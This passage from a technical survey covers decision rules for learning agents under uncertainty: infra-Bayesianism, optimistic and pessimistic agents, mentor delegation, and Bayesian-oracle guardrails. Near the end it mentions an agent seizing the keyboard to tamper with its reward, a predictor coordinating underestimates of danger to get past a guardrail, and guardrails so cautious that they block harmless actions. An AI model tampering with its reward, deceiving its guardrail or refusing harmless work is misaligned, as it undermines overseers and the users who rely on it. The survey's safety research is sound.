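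A side effect of consistency is that when an observation rules out an environment, its weight falls to 0 but its offset stays. If that offset is low, it caps the guarantee whatever the agent does next, and the agent may become indifferent between good and bad actions in the remaining environments. The consistent set K doesn't keep anything from environments that have been ruled out.

### A world too large to model

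The update solves a problem that arises even when the true environment is on the list. Infra-Bayesianism is also meant to cope when it isn't. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) gives a simple example of what can go wrong. In each round, an agent can bet one point on heads, bet one point on tails, or stay out. It starts with equal weight on two models of the coin, which put the probability of heads at 0.9 and 0.4. The true probability is 0.6. The second model fits the results better, so the agent's belief converges on it, and the agent ends up betting on tails in every round, losing 0.2 points per round on average. No result is impossible under either model, so K never shrinks and nothing in the agent's calculations reveals the mistake.

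Adding a third model with heads at 0.6 would fix this. Kosoy argues that an agent in the real world cannot always fix its list this way, because the world contains the agent. If the agent had an exact prediction of its own behaviour, it could read the prediction and do the opposite. Another argument is that an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each one must take less computation to run than the agent itself, but an exact model of a world that includes the agent would take at least as much. This argument depends more on running time than on size, since a short program can contain a full description of itself.

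*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) adds two more such cases, agents that modify themselves and agents that interact with one another. Two agents of similar power cannot both model each other exactly. All these situations are usually called *non-realizable*, meaning that no hypothesis under consideration is exactly true.

Kosoy's answer is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the world. Suppose the world is an endless sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits come from a process too complex for the agent to model. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and those probabilities will be wrong. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be the set of all distributions in which the even bits are 0, with no restriction on the odd ones. That set contains the true distribution, however complex the odd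 bits are.

If the agent can bet one point on each bit or stay out, then under this hypothesis it should bet on 0 at the even positions and stay out at the odd ones. That earns one point for every two bits, whatever the odd bits are.

An agent usually has several such hypotheses, for example that the even bits are all 0, that they are all 1, or that each bit differs from the one before. It assigns them prior weights, as a Bayesian would, but assumes the worst within each. With w(h) for the prior weight of hypothesis h, the value of a policy is

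value = sum over h of w(h) · ( min over environments e in h of the expected reward in e ).

Both treatments in the earlier sections are special cases of infra-Bayesianism. If there is only one hypothesis and it contains all the candidates, the best policy's value is the worst-case value. If each hypothesis contains a single environment, the best policy's value is the prior value. Most infra-Bayesian agents fall between these two cases.

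### Infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism replaces the probability distribution with an infradistribution. In its simplest form, this is a closed, convex set of probability distributions ("convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members). With only two outcomes, the set amounts to a range for the probability of one of them, such as 0.3 to 0.45. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the introduction that Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend, uses only sets of this type. The general form also gives each member a weight and an offset, so that the agent can update consistently. In both forms, the value of a bet is its lowest score over the set.

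Kosoy prefers an equivalent definition that doesn't use sets. A probability distribution can be treated as a rule that assigns each possible bet an expected value. This rule is linear, so the value of an even mixture of two bets is the average of their values. An infradistribution is a rule that also gives a better bet at least as high a value. However, it only has to be concave, meaning that a mixture is worth at least the average. In the blind levers example, either pull is worth 0, but an even mixture of the two is worth 1/2.

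### What the agent can count on

A Bayesian learner's usual guarantee assumes that the prior gives the true environment positive weight. For the infra-Bayesian guarantee, it is enough that the prior gives positive weight to one hypothesis whose set contains the true environment. If the class of hypotheses is learnable, the agent eventually does about as well as if it had assumed that hypothesis from the start. It is therefore guaranteed at least the hypothesis's worst-case performance, minus a loss from learning that becomes negligible in the long run. In the bit-sequence example, the agent would learn to bet on the even positions without ever predicting an odd one.

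This guarantee has limits. A very broad hypothesis is easy to satisfy but may guarantee almost nothing, while a narrow one may exclude the truth. If the truth lies outside every set, the guarantee doesn't apply, as with a list of exact models. Some problems with irreversible mistakes also aren't learnable, because trying an action to learn about it can ruin the agent's prospects. At the time of the AXRP interview, Kosoy had numerical bounds on the loss from learning only for some toy settings.

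### Do worst cases swamp the choice?

In the finch example, the pessimistic fifth expert could make a worst-case planner do nothing, and critics raise the same objection to infra-Bayesianism. A person might have a fatal stroke within seconds, but nobody should choose a policy based on how well it does in that case.

Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent still has a prior over hypotheses, so it doesn't plan for the worst imaginable case. One hypothesis may put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis fits and use the limit in its planning. The agent assumes the worst only about things that no hypothesis in its prior constrains.

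The discussion under Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction covers a version with a meteor. An agent can either play a game, which earns 0.7 points unless a meteor strikes, or say farewells, which earns 0.1 points either way.

| How the agent treats the meteor | Play | Say farewell |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis that allows both "meteor" and "no meteor" | 0 | 0.1 |
| Two hypotheses, with a weight of 0.05 on "meteor" | 0.665 | 0.1 |

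The agent says farewell in the first row, where the worst case determines its choice, and plays in the second. If the meteor made every action worthless, it would add the same constant to each score in the second row and so would not affect the choice. The same is true of a hypothesis whose guarantee is capped by the offset of an environment already ruled out, so the prior also reduces that side effect of the update.

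The reply shows that infra-Bayesianism doesn't force the agent into paralysis. But the modeller has to decide which possibilities share a hypothesis and which get separate weights, and in this example that decision alone determines what the agent does. The weight of 0.05 also has to be justified, as the finch expert's weight did.

### The first working agent

For several years infra-Bayesianism was almost entirely theoretical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, May 2026) presented the first implementation. It handles problems in which the state never changes, mainly bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses between "arms" that pay out with unknown probabilities. The program stores only the corners of each infradistribution, because the lowest score always occurs at a corner and the update creates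 no new ones.

As a check, Aryal and colleagues first gave the agent a single weighted measure, so it had no others to consider when looking for the worst case. In four two-armed bandit problems, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In the next test, arm 1 gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism may pick new values in every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret, the shortfall compared with the best arm, is at most 0.3 per round. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can have a regret of up to 0.5. This comparison depends on the prior, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent learns nothing in this test. It would stay with arm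 2 even after a long run of better results from arm 1, because the mechanism could change as soon as the agent switched.

The most informative test is the trap bandit. One arm gives 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is which, but assumes the worst about whether the world is safe. It competes with two Bayesian agents that have a prior on the world being risky. One is greedy and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The other uses Thompson sampling, drawing a model at random from its current belief and acting as if that model were true.

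| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior on "risky" | Catastrophe rate | Median total regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 | 144.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.99 | 0.075 | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 | 960.0 |
| 99% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 | 950.4 |
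| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.000 | 39.6 | 40.0 |
| 1% | Bayesian, greedy | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Bayesian, Thompson | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian. The figures fit runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trapped arm loses 9.6 points on average and each pull of the worse arm in a safe world loses 0.4. A regret of 39.6 then means that the agent took the worse arm 99 times. The agent learns which arm gives the higher reward and uses that knowledge to avoid that arm.

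These losses also show how wrong the Bayesian agent's prior has to be for it to fail. An agent that knows which arm gives the higher reward should avoid that arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%, the point where the expected losses from the two choices are equal (0.04 · 9.6 = 0.96 · 0.4). The agents that failed started with a probability of 1%, when the true probability was 99%. A Bayesian with almost any less confident prior would have been cautious too. The experiment therefore supports the infra-Bayesian agent for cases where nobody can say whether the risk is nearer 1% or 99%, and it shows how much reward that caution loses when the risk is small.

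The implementation handles only small sets of hypotheses and finitely many outcomes. It doesn't yet plan over several steps, so the experiments don't test the agent on tasks where an early action changes what it can do later. Aryal and colleagues also note that their bounds on regret still grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### When the environment predicts the agent

The agent also cannot exactly model an environment that contains a predictor of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds a small sum and an opaque box may hold a large one. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. Taking both always adds the small sum, but agents who do so usually find the opaque box empty.

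Aryal and colleagues make the transparent box worth 1 point and the opaque one, when full, worth 10. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. Their agent chose correctly on both sides of this threshold. But it was given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to be cautious about. The test shows that the program can score a policy when rewards depend on the policy itself. Evidential decision theory, which treats the agent's own choice as evidence about the contents of the box, gives the same answer here.

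Kosoy's theoretical treatment doesn't give the agent a model of the predictor. The hypothesis allows any prediction, and adds that the agent receives an infinite reward if it ever proves a prediction wrong. With a perfect predictor and the same payoffs, the agent's calculation is:

| Choice | If the predictor expected one box | If it expected both | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 10 | Infinite | 10 |
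| Take both | Infinite | 1 | 1 |

A false prediction would trigger the infinite reward, so it is never the worst case. The agent therefore plans as if the prediction will be right and takes one box. The infinite reward never conflicts with experience, because a perfect predictor never makes a false prediction. Kosoy later replaced this reward with an empty set of outcomes, which represents an impossible event.

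The method fails if the agent can see into both boxes and the predictor fills the second only if it expects the agent, on seeing it full, to take only that box. A predictor that wrongly expects the agent to take both leaves the second box empty. The agent then never sees it full and cannot prove the prediction wrong, so the worst case may include this mistake. Kosoy's condition for success is that outcomes do not depend on what the agent would choose in a situation with probability zero.

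### Caution that fades when the models fit

The infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit remained cautious through 99 rounds of a safe world. Lanzani describes an agent whose caution depends on its record. It has a list of models and a belief over them, which it updates by Bayes' rule, but it also worries that the true model is missing. It scores an action by

score = sum over models q of b(q) · min over p of [ expected reward under p + (1/λ) · R(p, q) ].

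For each model q on the list, an imagined opponent may replace q with another distribution p. The opponent incurs a penalty that increases with the relative entropy R(p, q), which measures how far p departs from q. The number λ measures the agent's concern that the true model is missing from the list. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is too large for the opponent to depart much from q, and the agent behaves like a Bayesian. As λ grows, the agent's behavior approaches maximin.

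After t rounds, Lanzani's preferred rule sets

λ = LLR / (c · t),

where c is a positive constant. LLR is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the results fit the best distribution from a much wider class than the best model on the list. If the true model is on the list, this advantage stays small, and dividing by t makes the concern vanish. If it isn't, the advantage grows in proportion to t and some concern remains.

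In the coin example, the true probability, 0.6, has an average advantage of 0.081 per round over the best listed model, 0.4, so λ settles at 0.081/c. A bet on tails scores below zero once λ exceeds 0.405. If c is below 0.2, the agent therefore stops betting on tails and stays out, avoiding the Bayesian's loss of 0.2 points per round. With a larger c, it keeps betting on tails and losing.

Lanzani proves that, for each decision problem that meets certain conditions, some c makes the agent safe and consistent, up to any chosen margin. "Safe" means that its long-run average is at least what it could guarantee against every outcome. "Consistent" means that it does as well as the best action if its list contains the truth, or something close enough. No single c is right for every problem. Dividing by t matters too, because for some problems no rule that reacts much more or much less strongly achieves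 both properties.

The rate at which concern fades also determines how the agent eventually behaves when the true model is not on its list. If its behaviour settles, a lenient agent acts like a Bayesian who trusts the best-fitting wrong model, and an overly demanding one becomes a maximin agent. An agent that follows Lanzani's rule stays moderately cautious, but its behaviour may never settle. When the models fit the results of an action well, its concern falls and it tries a bolder action. The models fit the bolder action's results poorly, so its concern rises and it retreats. Lanzani uses such cycles to interpret swings in monetary policy between conservative and aggressive phases.

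Lanzani's agent considers only the current round, whereas infra-Bayesianism aims for plans that stay consistent over many rounds. The theorem's conditions also exclude bandits, where one arm's results may give no information about another. A good record is also weak evidence against a rare disaster. The regret figures in the trap bandit imply a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull. At that rate, an agent that pulled the trapped arm 100 times would see no catastrophe in 37% of runs. If its models left out the trap, they would have fitted well throughout those runs, and the agent's concern would have faded.

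## The pessimistic agent and its mentor: mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent stands in a corridor with two doors. In environment 1, the left door leads to a room that gives 1 point per round forever, and the right door leads to a room that never gives any. In environment 2, the rooms are swapped. The agent can never leave a room it has entered, and nothing in the corridor shows which environment it is in. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, credit the example to a 2005 book by Hutter, in which the rooms are heaven and hell.

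As with the blind levers, each environment has a perfect plan, but no policy is certain to succeed in both. The bad room is a trap, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines as a state after which the agent's regret grows in proportion to time, whatever it does.

Now suppose the agent can also wait in the corridor, which pays 0.6 points per round. The average points per round are:

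| Policy | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the left door | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Open the right door | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin between the doors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait forever | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A maximin agent waits in the corridor forever. Nothing it observes there rules out either model, so its consistent set stays {1, 2}. But maximin doesn't always keep an agent out of traps. If the corridor's reward were only 0.4, the coin toss would have the best guarantee, and a maximin agent allowed to randomise would end up in the bad room half the time.

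Like the lookout beside the two paths, a window onto the rooms would solve the problem if it were safe in every candidate environment. But if the list also includes an environment 3 in which opening the window ends all rewards, a maximin agent goes back to waiting, because that one model determines its choice, as the fifth expert's model did for the finches.

### Optimists learn by being wrong

*Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) studies an agent that assumes the best. The agent has a finite list of deterministic environments, one of which is the true one.

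1. Among the environments still consistent with the history, choose the one that allows the highest total reward.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment.
3. After each observation, delete every environment that predicted something else. If the chosen environment is among them, return to step 1.

Suppose that one of ten levers pays a point on every pull and the others never pay. There are ten candidate models, one for each lever that might pay. The optimist pulls lever 1 first because candidate 1 predicts a point per round. If it gets no point, it moves on to lever 2, and so on, so it can fail at most nine times.

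The same counting argument applies to any finite list of deterministic environments. Each failed prediction removes at least one candidate and never the true one, so a list of m candidates allows at most m − 1 failures. After the last failure, the agent earns exactly what its chosen environment predicts. That environment was the most favourable of the remaining candidates, which include the true one, so no policy could earn more in the true environment. The chosen environment may still be wrong, but only about actions the agent never takes.

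Sunehag and Hutter turn this into a bound on errors. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total reward is at most 10, and rewards more than 44 rounds away add less than 0.1 to it. The agent's policy can therefore fall short of the best one by more than 0.1 only in the 44 rounds before a failed prediction. With ten candidates, there are at most nine failed predictions, so this can happen in at most 9 · 44 = 396 rounds, however long the agent runs.

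The bound grows in proportion to the number of environments. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) improve on this for environments made up of "laws", each of which predicts only part of what happens. Their improved bound grows with the number of laws instead. For example, if each of twenty features follows one of two laws, 40 laws generate about a million environments.

When outcomes are random, the history may never contradict a false environment. The 2012 agent therefore deletes an environment once the history's probability under it falls below a fraction z of the highest probability under any candidate. With m candidates, the agent eventually comes as close to optimal as desired with probability at least 1 − z(m − 1). For eleven candidates and z = 0.001, this bound is 99%. A smaller z makes the agent less likely to delete the true environment, but false candidates stay on the list longer.

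### One trap is enough

In the corridor, the optimist opens the left door, since the agent could get 1 point per round in either environment and environment 1 comes first on the list. If environment 2 is true, the agent receives nothing and deletes environment 1. The bound allows this one error, but the agent loses all future reward because of it. It would have opened the door even if the corridor gave 0.99 points per round.

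The theorem still holds because it compares the agent with the best policy *from its current position*. In the bad room every policy earns nothing, so the agent makes no further errors. Sunehag and Hutter admit that an agent could satisfy such a bound by destroying itself. They suggest that a pessimist first rule out every action that leads to disaster in some candidate environment, and that an optimist then choose among the rest. In the original example this rules out both doors, so the agent has to consider them again.

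The problem gets worse when the list contains every computable environment. The 2011 paper *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* calls an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if it plays optimally in the limit in every environment of a class. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They assume only that the true environment doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever.

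Their proof starts from something the agent has tried n times, such as jumping off a roof. Some computable environment matches everything seen so far but gives maximal reward forever after jump n + 1. To be optimal in that environment too, the agent has to jump again, and the same argument applies to every later jump. The agent therefore tries everything infinitely often, and if each try of some course of action carries at least a fixed chance of destroying it, it is eventually destroyed. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether jumping from high enough would make flight possible, and realized that not testing this might mean missing a huge opportunity.

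A Bayesian agent can decide that an action is no longer worth testing. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action gives a reward of 1/2, while another gives 0 until an unknown date, which may never come, and 1 from then on. Trying the second action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt in round 100, another try has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying, even though it may miss the date.

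### Asking someone who knows the way

If the agent can't learn in the corridor and can't recover from a mistake, it has to get the missing knowledge elsewhere. Kosoy lets the agent delegate a decision to an advisor and observe the advisor's action. The advisor never enters a trap, and in every state it takes the best long-run action with probability above a fixed minimum. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an MDP and how the advisor would behave in it.

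The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its current belief and follows the best policy for that hypothesis over a stretch of rounds. It discards hypotheses whose probability has become very low. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and if not, it delegates to the advisor.

In the corridor, the agent delegates immediately because, whichever door is considered, the advisor would never open it in one of the two environments. If the advisor opens the left door, the agent can rule out environment 2 before seeing the room. This inference is only as reliable as the assumption that the advisor avoids traps.

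Kosoy proves that when the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on its average regret per round falls by a factor of 10, while the bound on the number of delegations rises only by a factor of 10. The result applies to finite lists of MDPs with finitely many states.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the restriction to finite lists and MDPs. Their agent has a countable list of world-models, which may depend on the whole history, and a countable list of mentor-models. It starts with a positive weight on each and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. A number β between 0 and 1 sets its pessimism. In each round, the agent does the following:

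1. Take the world-models in order of posterior weight, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds β.
2. Find the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over these models. Call this guarantee Y. Rewards and values run from 0 to 1.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights, and let X be the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
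4. Draw a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2.
5. If X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0, let the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, take the action from step 2.

The agent is therefore more likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own guarantee. Because Z can be arbitrarily small, even a slight advantage gives the agent some chance of asking.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has three models. In model A (weight 0.70), the good room is on the left. In model B (weight 0.25), it is on the right. In model C (weight 0.05), every action earns no reward.

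| β | Models considered | Y | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A | 1 | Opens the left door |
| 0.9 | A and B | 0.6 | Waits, and sometimes asks |
| 0.99 | A, B and C | 0 | Asks |

In the middle row, the agent might draw model A and a mentor-model that opens the left door. Then X is 1, and the agent asks the mentor if Z is below 0.4, which has probability 1/5. If the mentor opens the left door and the room gives a reward, that refutes models B and C. Unlike Kosoy's agent, this one updates its world-models only on what happens after the mentor acts, not on which action the mentor chose.

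### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's would, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero. The proof relies on the models with the most weight coming to predict correctly the consequences of the actions the agent actually takes. If the mentor's policy kept looking better than the agent's, the agent would keep asking and would learn the mentor's results well enough to plan for them.

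The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, calling heads always earns 1, calling tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin and so earns 3/4 on average. In the long run the agent calls heads more than half the time, whatever β is.

These results hold in the limit and give no bound on how long the agent takes to approach it. The comparison with the mentor also starts from the agent's current position, as in the optimist's theorem, so an agent with β = 0.6 that has entered a trap does as well as its mentor would in that trap. Protection from traps requires a separate theorem.

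### Respecting precedent

Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes E for the first time. If E ever happens, the mentor probably chose the action that caused it. Nobody needs to describe E to the agent or even know what it is.

The proof uses the true environment, μ, and a false model, μ_E, that behaves exactly like μ until E happens, after which every reward is 0.

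- As long as E has not happened, μ and μ_E give every observation the same probability. No evidence can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights never changes.
- The weight of the truth is unlikely to fall far. The probability that it ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c.
- The models left out in step 1 have a total weight below 1 − β. If μ_E has more weight than that, the agent must be considering it.
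- Under μ_E, a plan that causes E now is worth 0. The agent therefore chooses a plan with a positive guarantee, or asks the mentor if there is none.

Writing w(μ_E) for the prior weight of μ_E, the result is

probability that the agent never causes E first ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

If w(μ_E) is 0.001, then β = 0.99 guarantees nothing, because the fraction is 10. With β = 0.99999, the guarantee is 99%.

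The theorem needs several assumptions. The agent's list of world-models must include the true environment, and its list of mentor policies must include the mentor's actual policy. The list of world-models must also contain μ_E. Cohen and Hutter therefore include every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory, and restrict E to events that a program can recognise within similar limits. Actual rewards must stay above some positive number, so that the agent's guarantee cannot stay at 0 forever. The mentor must be someone who would not cause the catastrophe. The agent also needs more computing power than any real machine has, unless its list of models is very simple.

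Safety also depends on the agent choosing only among deterministic policies. Cohen and Hutter remark that some deterministic policy is always optimal, which is true for a single environment but not for the worst case over several, as in the blind levers example. An agent that may randomise could choose a policy that causes E with probability 1/2, because such a policy can still have a positive value under μ_E. The maximin agent randomises in this way when it tosses a coin between the doors if the corridor's reward is 0.4.

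The algorithm in the paper's appendix also differs slightly from the definition. It takes the minimum over models again at every future step, so the worst-case model can change from one step to the next, as in the storm problem. Its guarantee can therefore be lower than the one in step 2.

### The price of a high β

The proof never uses the fact that E is bad. If no one has ever pressed a green button, there is a model in which pressing it ends all rewards, and describing that model takes only a few extra lines of code. An agent with a high enough β won't press the button until the mentor does, even if the button does nothing or cures a disease. As β rises, the agent avoids more kinds of new events, including useful ones.

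A low β has the opposite problem. Near 0, the agent acts on its single most probable model and ignores dangers that only other models predict. No general rule gives the right value in between, because the right β for a given catastrophe depends on w(μ_E), which the designer cannot calculate without knowing the true environment. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model μ gains weight. This helps only up to a point, because μ_E gains weight in the same proportion and the ratio between the two stays fixed. If μ_E starts with a thousandth of μ's weight, 99% safety requires a β of at least about 0.99999, however long the mentor acts alone.

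Cohen and Hutter still expect a very pessimistic agent to outperform a human mentor. They argue informally that an agent with β = 0.99 should use any pattern that it is more than 99% sure of, and that people very often miss such patterns. They also cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, in which planning for the worst case without any limit did more harm than good.

Their other informal argument is about an agent that could tamper with its own reward. Suppose one model predicts that the reward equals the number typed at a certain keyboard, and another predicts that it depends on how satisfied the operators are. A Bayesian agent might gain from taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models expects little reward from doing so, since the operators would be unhappy. Cohen and Hutter say that such a reassuring argument needs more rigour than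 they have given it.

### A committee with one correct member

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of models to check another agent's actions. One of the models is assumed to be correct, but most of the others may disagree with it about how dangerous an action is, so following the majority could be unsafe. Using the highest estimate of danger from any model is safe, but it allows a model that has become very implausible to determine the result.

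Their rule sorts the theories by posterior weight and keeps a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. In this made-up example, the question is whether to allow an action:

| Theory | Posterior weight | Share of the weight so far | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
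| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

With α = 0.1, the rule keeps A and B, and the highest estimate is 0.02. With α = 0.05, it also keeps C, which raises the highest estimate to 0.30. With α = 0.01, it keeps D too, which raises it to 0.90. The weighted average over all four theories is 0.054. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 10% risk would allow this action if it used α = 0.1 or the weighted average, but would block it if it used α = 0.05 or α = 0.01.

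Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate among the kept theories is never below the true probability of harm, for any action. The main step, as in Cohen and Hutter's proof, is to show that with that probability the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight, so the rule never drops it. If observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule also works eventually. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and probability of harm, but the theorem gives no bound on how much data this requires.

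### The exploding bandit

To test these rules, Bengio and colleagues built a game around a machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten known yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add a point to the arm's average reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, each with the same prior weight. An episode lasts up to 25 rounds, but a reward above a certain limit makes the machine explode, which ends the episode. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold.

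Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail rarely blocked anything when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. When α was near 0, it blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary posterior average, sometimes with lower reward and more explosions.

The theorem applies only when α is very small, because the true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024 and a 95% guarantee therefore requires an α below about 0.00005. Even a guardrail that knew the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1, since a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious rule to the average in practice, although the average lacks the guarantee.

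### Bayes' rule for the set, the worst case for the action

Both methods use Bayes' rule to choose a set of models, then plan for the worst case within that set. Evidence can therefore remove a pessimistic model from consideration even if no observation has ruled it out, which cannot happen when the agent plans for the whole consistent set K. Within the chosen set, however, a model's weight makes no difference. In the example, theory C has the same influence with a weight of 0.08 as it would with 0.30, and it has none once its share falls below α.

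The cut-off also depends on how the modeller divides up the possibilities. Suppose theory C is split into eight variants with a weight of 0.01 each. At α = 0.05, the rule of Bengio and colleagues drops all of them, and the estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.02 although no one has learned anything. The theorem still holds because it requires a smaller α when the prior weight of each variant is smaller. Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 0.95 would still include some of the variants, because it adds models until they cover 95% of the weight.

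Neither method can use evidence to choose between models that differ only in their predictions about situations that have never occurred. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a theory that predicts harm and one that predicts *recorded* harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both until the records first become inaccurate. If the theory that predicts harm counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

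Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, because some simple theory may always predict harm from a harmless action. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. They also leave open how to compute the posterior, how to search it for cautious theories, and how to stop an agent from exploiting errors in the estimates.

### Work since 2024

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger guarantees for an agent with a mentor. Its algorithm works in MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. Regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than time, so their averages per round fall towards zero. Cohen and Hutter gave no such rates, and Kosoy's result covered only finitely many states. The agent achieves this by applying what it learns in one state to others it treats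 as similar, so the guarantee depends on those states actually being alike.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor. In each round it can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent abstains when an input looks too unfamiliar. If every input is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to learn when committing gives a positive reward, and no algorithm can keep regret growing more slowly than time.

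Work on guardrails has moved towards building the predictor. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that estimates the probability that another system's planned action will cause harm, considering the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is too high. It can also reject questions whose premise is nearly impossible, because probabilities that depend on such a premise are unreliable.

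In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues develop this into a system with a different kind of guarantee. The predictor is trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. The guardrail now uses the predictor's estimate of harm instead of the earlier maximum over plausible theories. It withholds an answer if giving it would make harm too much more likely than abstaining would.

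According to the theorem, training is unlikely, under certain assumptions, to produce a predictor that is dangerous even behind the guardrail. The argument is that to cause serious harm, the predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors are rare among all possible ones, and nothing in the training favours them. Bengio and colleagues do not cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or from deliberate misuse by people. They specify what the system that prepares the training data must do, but give no finished algorithm for it.

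The guarantee is relative to the posterior, which may be wrong about the world. In the corridor with two equally likely environments, a perfect predictor would put the risk behind each door at 50%. The guardrail could keep the agent out of both rooms but could not determine which one the agent should enter.

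## Training in mazes: limiting regret when no policy succeeds everywhere

An agent in the corridor with two doors, with no window and no mentor, has no policy that is certain to succeed. It can still limit how far it falls short of what was possible. A policy's regret in an environment is the best result that any policy could get there minus the result of this one. The minimax regret rule chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

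minimax regret = min over σ of ( max over i of [ Vᵢ* − Vᵢ(σ) ] ).

Here Vᵢ(σ) is the expected reward of policy σ in environment i, and Vᵢ* is the highest expected reward any policy can achieve in i. Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951, and Sinn (1980) also credits Niehans, who published it in 1948.

Suppose option P scores 10 in environment A and 1 in environment B, while option Q scores 2 in both. Maximin picks Q because its lowest score is 2, while P's is 1. Minimax regret picks P because P is never more than 1 point worse than Q, while Q is 8 points worse than P in A.

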